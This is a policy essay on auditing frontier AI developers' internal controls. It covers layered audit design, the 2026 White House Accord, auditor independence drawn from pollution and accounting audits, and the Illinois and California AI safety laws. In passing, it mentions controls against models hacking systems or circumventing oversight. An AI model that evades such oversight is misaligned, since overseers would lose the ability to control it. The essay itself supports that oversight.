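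Companies normally audit high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues accept this as a baseline but suggest auditing more often after serious incidents. They also suggest rapid reviews that give limited assurance within six to eight weeks. Even a rapid review could have come too late to affect how Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally before announcing it. More frequent manual audits would also take safety staff away from their main work.

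Continuous auditing, in which software constantly checks controls, could find an expired credential on the day it expires. It would work well for the 90-day access rule. But it is expensive to build, many internal audit teams lack the skills to run it, and somebody has to check the auditing software too.

Internal auditors are supposed to have unrestricted access to whatever they need. Gomez and colleagues divide this into four kinds of information: structural, such as organisation charts and board minutes; procedural, such as system documentation; operational, such as interviews and incident records; and technical, such as logs, test results and model weights.

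If security concerns prevent technical access, the paper recommends that internal auditors give only limited assurance and explain how the lack of access affects their conclusions. This is sensible, but logs and weights are not equally sensitive, so a company that refuses access to both for the same reason is withholding more than it needs to.

### What an outside auditor can take on trust

If internal audit has already checked all 400 access grants from the earlier example, an outside auditor can rely on that work instead of starting again. Under ISAE 3000, she must first evaluate internal audit's objectivity and competence, whether it works systematically with proper quality control, and whether its work is adequate for her purpose. She remains responsible for her own opinion even if internal audit misled her. In turn, the IIA's standards require the head of internal audit to coordinate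 with other assurance providers and consider relying on their work.

An outside auditor can evaluate internal audit's work by repeating some of it. She might randomly choose 25 of the 400 checks and redo them from the original records. If she agrees with internal audit every time, she can be 95% confident that it got no more than about 11% of the checks wrong. That may be good enough for routine approvals that require little judgment, especially if she has other evidence that the team is competent.

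The outside auditor should do her own tests where a mistake would matter most or where internal audit would find it hardest to be objective. For example, she should check for herself that the list of grants is complete, and examine overrides by senior executives, who may influence the internal auditors' careers. She should also reach her own view on whether a deviation was serious. If internal audit helped design a control, she should not rely on its test of that control.

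Auditors who coordinate save time and can find gaps in coverage. Schuett warns that uncoordinated reports can leave a board with "assurance fatigue". Some duplication is still useful, however. If internal audit and the outside auditor divide the 400 grants, they finish sooner but can't catch each other's mistakes.

Developers have described a related kind of outside check. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body for frontier AI companies, and Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) sets out its members' approaches. In what it calls confirmatory assessments, outsiders examine how a developer did its own evaluations and whether the results support its conclusions. These assessments can take three forms:

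- **Replication testing** means running the developer's evaluations again. Assessors usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a danger threshold. This can reveal coding errors or biased scoring, but it takes time and computing power, may need a nearly identical model, and won't give exactly the same answers each time.
- **Methodology review** means checking whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A quiz about pathogens, for instance, may measure general knowledge of microbiology instead of the ability to make a weapon. A reviewer who only reads the test design won't find mistakes that staff made while running it.
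- **Holistic review** means following the argument from the evidence to the developer's safety conclusion. A reviewer may find a hidden assumption or a claim that goes beyond the data. But the documents describe how safeguards should work, so she may not learn how they work in practice.

The Frontier Model Forum says third-party assessments can complement internal safety processes and corporate governance but can't replace them. It leaves developers to decide when and how deeply to involve outsiders. All three forms of assessment concern evaluations and safety arguments, so they can't replace an audit of access controls either.

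### How several layers can miss the same problem

Extra layers help much less when they all depend on the same evidence. Suppose the risk staff, internal audit and the outside auditor each miss an unapproved use of a model 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%

Now suppose they all read the same log, which omits 10% of unapproved uses. Nobody can find those. To keep each checker's overall miss rate at 20%, assume that each independently misses one in nine of the uses that do appear. The chance that all three miss an unapproved use is then

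0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 0.101, or about 10%

The layers are now more than twelve times as likely to fail together, even though each checker is as good as before. A fourth checker using the same log would barely help, because the chance that they all fail could never drop below 10%. But a fourth checker with a separate record, such as the cloud supplier's bills, would cut that chance to about 5% even if she found only half of all unapproved uses, assuming that what she misses is unrelated to what the log misses. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why adding a second source of evidence can help more than having another person check the first.

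Layers of oversight can fail together when they answer to the same executive. Suppose the head of research sets the risk team's budget, decides whether the head of internal audit is promoted, and manages the outside auditor's access. Even without orders to hide anything, the risk staff may soften an objection, internal audit may choose an easier subject, and the outside auditor may never hear that the head of research overrode the risk team. The board then gets three reassuring reports and may reasonably but wrongly treat them as independent confirmation.

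The board committee can reduce this risk by appointing the head of internal audit itself, setting that person's pay and deciding any dismissal. It should also meet both sets of auditors without executives present, and receive written objections in full instead of a summary from the person who overruled them. These measures are less useful if the directors are loyal to the chief executive or don't understand what they are reading. Someone on the committee needs enough technical knowledge to ask why the tests covered last month's checkpoint instead of a newer one.

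### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a short agreement based on such layers. Infosecurity Magazine lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

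The Accord begins by making each company responsible for developing its technology safely and in a way that builds trust with customers and the public. It calls for every company training and deploying frontier models to have robust internal processes and controls, so that the technology behaves as intended and the company promptly finds and resolves problems. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text, including the four layers, under which each company will:

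1. Use robust internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls must also ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. Empower an internal team to ensure that all controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended, and that the company fixes any issues.
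3. Work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who will assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended.
4. Designate an independent committee of the board to oversee the teams operating the controls and the internal and external auditors and evaluators. The committee will receive their reports and ensure that the company fixes any issues they identify.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. They committed to the controls and audits whether or not anyone requires them, though according to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

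The Accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". National Law Review points out that it has no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge of supervision and does not require companies to publish audit reports. It also doesn't define an independent auditor or specify what the board committee must do about a serious finding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord doesn't set a single testing method either.

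The Accord comes closer to process assurance than most model testing does, because its outside auditor must assess whether controls work. The internal team is the weakest part of the design. The Accord requires the outside auditor and the board committee to be independent but does not require this of the internal team, so a company could use safety staff who report to the head of research. The team must also check the controls and ensure that problems are fixed, so if it makes the repairs itself, it will be testing its own work. The word "deployment" is unclear, since a company might argue that it covers only products for customers. The signatories could settle this by stating that it includes internal use.

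The companies met members of the administration's AI task force on 3 December and set some dates. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the dates, citing a White House statement that lists SpaceX in place of xAI.

| Deadline | Milestone |
|---|---|
| **31 December 2026** | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor; announce a process for implementing controls on models' alignment and unexpected access to systems |
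| **31 January 2027** | Have minimum internal standards for controls in place; "aim" to hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance with the Accord |

The statement names no auditors. The Accord accepts an "evaluator" as well as an auditor, so Anthropic might nominate METR, and OpenAI might nominate one of its embedded assessors. But the projects OpenAI's assessors are working on now would not satisfy the promise to assess whether the company's controls work.

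The new wording also makes the outside auditor's job less clear. Under the Accord, she assesses the company's monitoring, but under the December statement the companies hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". This may just be loose drafting, but if she runs the monitoring, the company will need someone else to audit it.

The companies could also hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards take effect. This would give the auditors time to comment on the standards, though they shouldn't write rules they will later test against. If the standards take effect on 31 January, a board committee meeting that day can learn whether the controls look well designed, but not whether they have worked under those standards. Even a three-month Type 2 examination could not finish before the end of April.

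## Who audits, who pays and who checks the auditors

By 31 December 2026, the companies behind the White House Accord should each have hired an external auditor. The Accord sets no qualifications for auditors, so the companies can pick whomever they like. An accounting firm, a security assessor and a non-profit that tests models could all plausibly do the job, but they would notice different problems and have different reasons to be lenient with the company.

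### The candidates

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) compares six kinds of private firm that could check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. It rates each kind high, medium or low on AI expertise, experience of compliance reviews and several other criteria. The ratings are informed judgments, and one author works at METR, which is itself a candidate. The table uses these ratings for its columns on controls and AI, and adds government institutes, which the paper did not rate.

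| | Experience with controls | Knowledge of frontier AI | Duties | Main conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Big Four accounting firms** (Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC) | High | Low | Professional rules on independence and evidence | Want to keep large clients; may sell them consulting |
| **Security assessors** | Medium | Low | Mostly contract, plus accreditation rules if they issue certificates | Want repeat business; may sell other security services |
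| **Specialist AI evaluators** | Low | High | Mostly contract and voluntary standards | Need access to future models; staff may come from developers or own shares in them |
| **Law firms** | Medium | Low | Loyalty and confidentiality owed to the client | May have to defend the same company later |
| **Government institutes** | Unrated; known mainly for testing models | Unrated, but strong in the UK | Public law | Political pressure; may need the developer's invitation |

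None of the private candidates scores high on both controls and AI. An accountant can check that a list of access grants is complete, but may not realise that a helpful-only version of a model needs its own approval. An evaluator would see this at once, but may never have drawn an audit sample. METR has gained experience since Homewood and colleagues gave evaluators their low rating in May 2025, but judging a risk report is rather different from testing 400 access grants.

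Evaluators are also scarce. In January, Brundage and colleagues estimated that METR had 21–50 staff and Apollo Research about 15–20. Apollo is placing six people at OpenAI, which would be roughly a third of its estimated staff.

Law firms are good at interviewing staff and gathering evidence. Homewood and colleagues count attorney-client privilege, which can keep a lawyer's findings confidential, as an advantage of using them. But this mainly benefits the company, which could commission a review and withhold unfavorable findings. Security assessors are better at protecting technical secrets, but Mandiant, one of those Homewood and colleagues name, belongs to Google. Google could hardly present Mandiant as an independent auditor, and Google's competitors might not want to give it access.

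Homewood and colleagues also rated consulting firms low on both AI expertise and compliance reviews. Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, is a consulting firm. They rated specialist AI audit firms middling on both but weak at protecting sensitive information, since these firms' usual clients deploy AI instead of building it.

A government institute doesn't need the developer's money. The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues. But Adjei, in *Trump is trusting Big Tech to protect us from AI disasters*, says the institute tests models largely by invitation. A government institute might also come under pressure over whom it hires if the officials it answers to distrust some evaluators. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, reports that Trump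 administration officials had distrusted many safety evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development.

Different kinds of auditor could work together. Homewood and colleagues suggest a Big Four accounting firm alone as a minimum, joined by an evaluation firm or other experts for a more thorough review. A joint audit costs more and can make it unclear who is responsible, so Brundage and colleagues want one lead auditor to answer for the whole audit. For controls on internal use, an accounting firm seems the better lead, because most of the work is testing records. The evaluator would judge whether the safety reviews behind those records made sense. The report should include any disagreement between them, because the lead could otherwise leave out the evaluator's objections without telling readers.

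### How an auditor comes to depend on the auditee

A developer normally chooses its auditor, pays her, agrees the scope, controls what she sees and decides whether to hire her again. If she finds that agents ran for a month on a model nobody had approved, nobody at the company needs to ask her to hide it. She knows before she writes her first draft that managers can argue that the research cluster was outside the scope, take three weeks to produce the logs, or invite other firms to bid for next year's audit.

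Lawfare's *Enforcement of Cybersecurity Regulations* draws on a 2002 article by Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore to explain why honest auditors can still be too generous. Auditors come to worry that clients dismiss firms that give bad reports, and ambiguous standards leave more room for this bias. A harsh report can also damage the relationship or lose the contract immediately, whereas a lenient one hurts the auditor only if something goes wrong later. These conditions apply to controls on unreleased models, because the standards are vague and the public might never hear of a failure.

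Lawfare gives two examples from cybersecurity. According to whistleblowers, Twitter never made the security improvements that the Federal Trade Commission ordered, yet outside assessors found its security sufficient even during a major breach. A unit of Ernst & Young (EY) began certifying Equifax's information security annually in 2011, and Equifax still suffered its 2017 breach. Neither case proves bias, since independent auditors can miss things too, but anyone who relied on those assessments would have been badly misled.

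Homewood and colleagues note that auditors have an opposing incentive to protect their reputations, because companies usually want a reputable auditor. This incentive works best where failures eventually become public, as they often do in financial auditing when a company collapses.

Financial auditors also try not to depend on any single client. Brundage and colleagues cite benchmarks of 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees as the point where one client's business may threaten independence. A specialist whose only clients were six equally large AI developers would get about 17% of its fees from each, so it would exceed both benchmarks even if it audited the entire industry. A Big Four firm would stay well below them because it has thousands of other clients, although the partner in charge of the audit might still depend heavily on that developer's business.

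A non-profit that evaluates frontier models without charging a fee still depends on developers for access to each new model, and a developer can stop providing it. Brundage and colleagues warn that this puts evaluators under implicit pressure to avoid findings that could lead a developer to cut off their access. METR has admitted that its need for good relations with developers made it slower to challenge redactions. Losing access could hurt a non-profit more than losing a client would hurt an accounting firm, because the non-profit's research, influence and ability to recruit may all depend on seeing the newest models.

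### A trial of paying auditors differently

Some of the best evidence on fixing these incentives comes from audits of factory pollution in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with Gujarat's environmental regulator. Plants there with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly audit from a firm they chose and paid.

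The existing rules included reasonable safeguards. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. But ordinary plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

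The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly placed about half in a treatment group and changed the system for them in four ways:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, which covered the average cost of the work and left a small profit.
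- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to these back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The researchers also back-checked some ordinary plants, without using the results to reward or punish anyone. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit, but 59% exceeded it in the back-checks. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

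In the treatment group, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, which would leave roughly 5% of readings falsely reported as compliant. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, and they reported higher pollution under the new arrangements. This suggests that the improvement came from better incentives rather than from recruiting more honest auditors.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for these plants, so they had the most to lose from an honest report. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off utilities to about a tenth of the plants in the study.

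The trial can't show which change mattered most, because every plant in the treatment group got all of the changes. Duflo and colleagues found some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped on its own. They also caution that the results may not apply to other sectors.

### What would work with six developers

Central payment would be the easiest feature to apply to AI audits. Developers could pay into a pool that none of them controls, and the pool's administrator could pay each auditor a fixed fee. The fee has to cover the work, as Gujarat's cheap audits show. If a proper audit costs $1 million and a firm offers to do it for $200,000, the developer should ask what work the firm would leave out.

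Back-checks would work well for facts in records. A second team could randomly choose a fifth of the access grants that the first auditor tested and compare the approval times again. It should do this at every developer, because if the overseer instead chose whole developers, each with a 20% chance, there would be a 26% chance (0.8⁶) of checking none of the six in a given year. The second team would also need a separate source of evidence, such as computing bills.

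An auditor's judgments are harder to back-check than her measurements. An engineering college could remeasure the smoke from a factory, but no instrument can measure whether a safety reviewer was right to approve a model. Paying auditors for accuracy would therefore be risky for anything beyond simple facts, since an auditor could earn her bonus by guessing what the team rechecking her work would think.

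Random assignment is the hardest feature of the Gujarat trial to apply to frontier AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, while only a few candidates know enough to audit a frontier AI developer, and some already work for a competitor. A new auditor might also spend months learning a developer's systems. An outside body could instead appoint an auditor from a short list for a fixed term, perhaps three years, that the developer can't cut short. This would still prevent the developer from choosing a lenient auditor or dismissing a strict one.

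None of this would secure access. A developer can leave a model off the inventory more easily than a plant can hide its chimney from an auditor. The Accord also has no penalties, so honest reports might change developers' behaviour less than they changed that of the dirtiest plants in Gujarat. There are also too few developers for a trial large enough to settle whether a new audit system worked.

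### Checking the auditors

Accreditation is the lightest form of oversight. An accreditation body checks that an audit firm has competent staff, suitable procedures and no obvious conflicts of interest, and can later withdraw its approval. This keeps out clearly unqualified firms, but Gujarat's ordinary auditors were also certified, and many of their reports were false.

In peer review, which is standard among American accountants, people from another firm examine a sample of a firm's completed work, normally every three years. They know what good work looks like. However, the firm under review usually chooses and pays its reviewer, so the reviewer depends on that firm much as an auditor depends on its client.

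The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is stronger. Congress created this non-profit corporation after Enron to oversee the auditors of public companies and brokers. It sets standards, inspects audit files, disciplines firms and publishes inspection reports. It published its latest reports on the six largest firms on 13 August, according to PCAOB (2026). Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion:

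| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Audits inspected in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Deloitte** | 21% | 14% | 5% | 64 |
| **EY** | 37% | 28% | 5% | 64 |
| **PwC** | 18% | 16% | 9% | 64 |
| **KPMG** | 26% | 20% | 13% | 64 |
| **Big Four together** | 26% | 20% | 8% | 256 |
| **Grant Thornton** | 54% | 48% | 33% | 27 |
| **BDO** | 86% | 60% | 34% | 29 |

The PCAOB picks most of the audits it inspects because they look risky, so these rates don't apply to all of a firm's work. A deficiency also doesn't necessarily mean that the client's accounts were wrong, as PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on Deloitte.

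Part of the improvement may not be real. George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, argues in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) that earlier trends would have predicted a Big Four rate of 14% to 17%. Meanwhile, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The PCAOB's new chairman is a former EY partner, and EY's rate fell the most. Last year all four firms' reports carried the same date, but this year the dates spanned nine weeks. Kramer suspects that firms persuaded the board or the SEC to remove findings, though he admits this is speculation. EY attributes its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

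Outsiders can't tell from the published rates whether audits improved or inspectors became more lenient. Results elsewhere are less encouraging. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they examined in 2025, down from more than 75% the year before. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that, in an international survey of regulators, the number of inspected listed-company audits with at least one finding has risen since 2022.

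Vien, in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*, reports that the PCAOB's chairman also plans to focus inspections less on individual audit files and more on firms' systems of quality control. This shift could reveal the causes of repeated mistakes, but a firm with excellent procedures can still do a bad audit.

A Big Four firm's record with the PCAOB is weak evidence of how well it would audit an AI developer's internal controls. The PCAOB oversees audits of public companies and brokers, so it would not normally inspect a report on who used an unreleased model.

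### The assessment firms' complaint about the Accord

Some of the sharpest criticism of the Accord comes from people who want to do the audits. Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, objects that it doesn't specify who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent quality review. She also wants requirements that smaller developers can afford.

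Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another assessment firm, makes a similar case in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), where he calls for rules for "people like me". He argues that a credible market would protect the public, as well as protecting careful auditors from competitors who undercut them with poor work.

Both firms stand to gain from such rules. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as Desai's article discloses, and a requirement for accreditation could shut out non-profits that know far more about frontier models. Their complaint is still correct, because the current Accord would let a developer hire a firm that depended on it for half its income and claim to have kept its promise. The fairest rules would require the audit team as a whole to have certain skills, so that an evaluator without an accounting licence could still take part.

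### Remedies and what they cost

Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. A researcher who helped write a company's access policy last year shouldn't lead this year's audit of it. But they estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI, and many of the best candidates have recently worked at a developer. They would therefore let recent employees do narrow technical work under someone else's lead. They would also bar lead auditors from directly owning equity in the developer and make everyone else disclose theirs, though former employees of private companies can't always sell their shares at short notice.

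Standard contracts with published terms would be cheaper than the separate agreements developers now negotiate with each evaluator. Those agreements are confidential, so readers often can't tell who could veto what. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations founded in December 2025, has a standard called AEF-1 under which payment can't depend on results and evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. With standard contracts, companies would lose some bargaining power and a few details of scope would have to stay private, but these are small drawbacks compared with the benefit of making it harder to shop for a lenient auditor.

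Changing who pays is more difficult. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, regulators, business customers and an industry levy as possible sources of funding, but recommend none of them because the evidence is thin. An insurer wants an accurate estimate of the risks it covers, but might exclude the catastrophes that worry the public most. Business customers have little reason to fund an audit of a model they will never use. A levy suits internal use best because it doesn't depend on anyone buying the model, but somebody independent must set the fee and choose the auditors. The paper calls for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026, which is also the Accord's deadline for hiring auditors, apparently under the usual payment arrangement.

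The PCAOB shows that a levy can fund an overseer at scale and keep it financially independent of the firms it inspects, but the overseer can still depend on politicians. Most of the PCAOB's $362.1 million budget for 2026 comes from a fee on public companies and brokers, according to the SEC (2026). The SEC approves the budget every year, and this year it made a 9.4% cut.

Brundage and colleagues nevertheless want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a non-profit that could set standards, repeat audits, fine audit firms and revoke their credentials. To make capture harder, they would give it varied sources of funding, let several governments appoint and remove board members, and reserve significant representation for people from outside both AI and auditing. Creating it would probably require legislation and could take years. It would also compete with auditors and developers for scarce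 experts.

Auditors may need some protection too. A lawsuit could ruin a small evaluator whose honest report lowered a developer's share price, so the evaluator might refuse to examine the most dangerous systems. Brundage and colleagues suggest a legal safe harbour for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. If it were too broad, it would also protect careless auditors, and people harmed by a model might be unable to hold either the auditor or the developer liable.

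Back-checks can begin without a new institution. Brundage and colleagues want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund independent analysis of audit quality now, including whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. A single developer could start by letting a second team repeat a random fifth of its auditor's tests and publish how often the results differed. Someone other than the developer would choose and pay that team.

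## What laws require of outside auditors

A developer can face a penalty for breaking a statute but not for breaking the White House Accord. Laws on frontier AI differ considerably, so it helps to ask the same five questions of each. Does it cover models that a company uses only internally? Must an outsider examine the developer? What does the outsider judge the developer against? Who sees the report? What happens if the report is bad?

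Three American states now have laws on the safety of frontier models. California and New York rely on what developers disclose about themselves. Illinois was the first to require an annual audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law firm Cooley sees this as part of a broader move from self-reporting to verification (*Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026).

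### The Illinois audit

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, places its main duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, each must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how it manages catastrophic risks. Each must also hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the section of the Act that contains these duties.

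The audit covers internal use. A framework must describe how the company reviews risks before it uses a model "extensively internally", how it secures unreleased weights, and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk from models that circumvent oversight. The Act gives circumvention as only one example, but OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers internal deployment only for that risk, so an Illinois auditor would have to ask whether the framework was broad enough.

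The Act covers only catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Few of the incidents that Anthropic's staff recorded with Mythos Preview would come close to those thresholds. An auditor would examine such incidents only if they broke a rule in the company's framework. The Act also doesn't define "extensively", so a developer could run a model for weeks and argue that its review wasn't yet due.

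Some duties fall outside the audit because they are in other sections of the Act. For example, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has happened, but the auditor has no express duty to check whether the developer did so. The auditor could still check this if the framework promised such reports.

The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who know frontier model safety. An accounting firm that brings in specialists could therefore qualify. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". This gives limited guidance, because American accountants use the first phrase for audits of financial statements, not for attestation work like SOC 2, and frontier AI has no agreed equivalent.

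Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the audit's results. These rules would stop an auditor from owning shares in the developer, but they don't clearly stop the auditor's firm from selling consulting services to the developer. They also don't limit how much of an auditor's income comes from one client or how many years the auditor can keep the job. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did under the old system.

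The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes under the Act. The Act doesn't mention model weights, so an audit of processes could satisfy it. It doesn't mention interviews or watching live systems either, and a developer could argue that neither counts as "materials".

To protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions are reasonable for training methods, but an auditor who can't keep notes on the access log will struggle to show later how she reached her conclusion, and a second auditor couldn't easily repeat her work. A sensible compromise would be to leave her full working papers in a locked room at the company, where a second auditor could read them.

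The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. She must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether it has appointed senior staff to implement them and given those staff enough power. The report lists the members of the audit team, their conflicts of interest, the methods they used and the kinds of information they reviewed. The lead auditor signs it.

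Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may redact trade secrets and anything whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The public would see more of this report than of a SOC 2 report, because the law does not restrict who can read the audit report or the publication of deviations.

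State officials may not see much more than the public, because they can request the report only "with redactions". The Act gives them no clear right to demand an unredacted copy. Lawmakers apparently expected officials to have one sometimes, though, because the Act exempts any unredacted copy they hold from freedom-of-information requests.

The Act sets no deadline for finishing the first audit and doesn't specify what period it must cover. A developer could therefore commission something like a Type 1 report instead of a more useful Type 2 report. The state could encourage the Type 2 approach without changing the law.

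Capitol News Illinois reports that lawmakers clarified the auditor's qualifications, the audit's contents and the protection of proprietary information after hearing concerns from Anthropic, the group Secure AI, Senate Republicans and the emergency management agency. They also moved the start of the audits from 2027 to 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says the Act itself takes effect on 1 January 2027, so some duties begin before the audits do.

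### Compliance or adequacy?

The Illinois auditor mainly judges whether a developer followed its framework, not whether the framework is good enough. The Act requires the framework to describe how the company "approaches" ten topics, and an honest description of a weak approach would meet that requirement. Even the auditor's recommendations are about improving the company's policies and processes "for ensuring compliance".

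The Act gives the auditor two ways to go a little further. First, it calls for a detailed assessment of internal controls, and it is hard to assess whether a safety executive has enough power without forming a view about how much is enough. Second, the section she audits bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so if a developer publicly claims that its internal models pose very low risk, she has a reason to ask what evidence supports the claim. However, the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so it still allows many optimistic claims.

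A developer violates the Act by skipping the audit or failing to comply with the framework. A report of serious deviations therefore gives the attorney general evidence for a lawsuit, but a bad report carries no penalty in itself, and the Act doesn't require the developer to fix what the auditor finds. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company that just meets the $500 million revenue threshold, the first penalty would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue. Only the attorney general can sue under the Act, which gives no official the power to stop a company from using a model.

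A developer can avoid duplicate audits by complying with a federal law or guidance document that Illinois recognises as equivalent. The federal document must require independent audits, so the voluntary Accord is unlikely to qualify.

### California's disclosure law

California's SB 53 came first, in September 2025, and Illinois copied much of it. *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) requires frameworks on the same ten topics, including internal use, but doesn't require anyone outside the company to check them.

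Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. According to AGORA's copy of the law, these summaries are exempt from public records requests. The office receives only the developer's own account, and a summary can leave out reasons to doubt the full assessment. The summary may also arrive late. On a three-month schedule, a developer's staff could use a model for as long as Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview before its announcement without a summary coming due.

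A developer must also publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, so a model that only staff use doesn't require a report. Giving a model to outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment either. The developer must disclose in the report the extent to which third-party evaluators helped assess the model, but it can comply by disclosing that it used none.

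Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) notes that companies already publishing the required information in system cards comply with the transparency requirement. A company faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, makes a misleading statement or breaks its own framework. California can therefore enforce policies that companies write for themselves, but without an audit or a whistleblower, its attorney general may never learn that a company broke one.

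### California's auditor laws

California passed two more laws about auditors on 9 September 2026, but neither requires an AI developer to hire one. SB 813 creates a class of approved auditors called independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 requires some auditors to register.

An early version of SB 813, summarised in BillTrack50's *CA SB813* (2025), would have had the attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify models. A later draft, described in an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, included a state commission and audits against an "advanced safety standard". The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has none of these and expressly does not require anyone to undergo an audit to develop, deploy or operate a model. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a "voluntary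 flexible framework".

California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating these organisations. It must consider whether they have enough expertise, manage conflicts of interest and are free from the control of the companies they assess. They may charge market rates but can't accept payment that depends on the result. Each must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and funding, but not on what it found at any developer.

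SB 813 gives developers one modest reason to volunteer for an audit. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive. A favourable audit might therefore help a developer show that it took care. For an unreleased model, this would matter only if the model's internal use harmed someone who could sue.

AB 1405 is closer to this subject because its final text defines a "covered AI audit" as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems for an AI model that are necessary for compliance with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct one without registering. SB 53 requires developers to comply with their own frameworks, so a voluntary audit of the controls in a framework could well be a covered audit. An outside auditor who tested a Californian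 developer's 90-day access rule might then have to register, even though no law required the test. The state agency may need to issue regulations to settle whether such audits are covered.

The law's independence rules are more detailed than those in Illinois:

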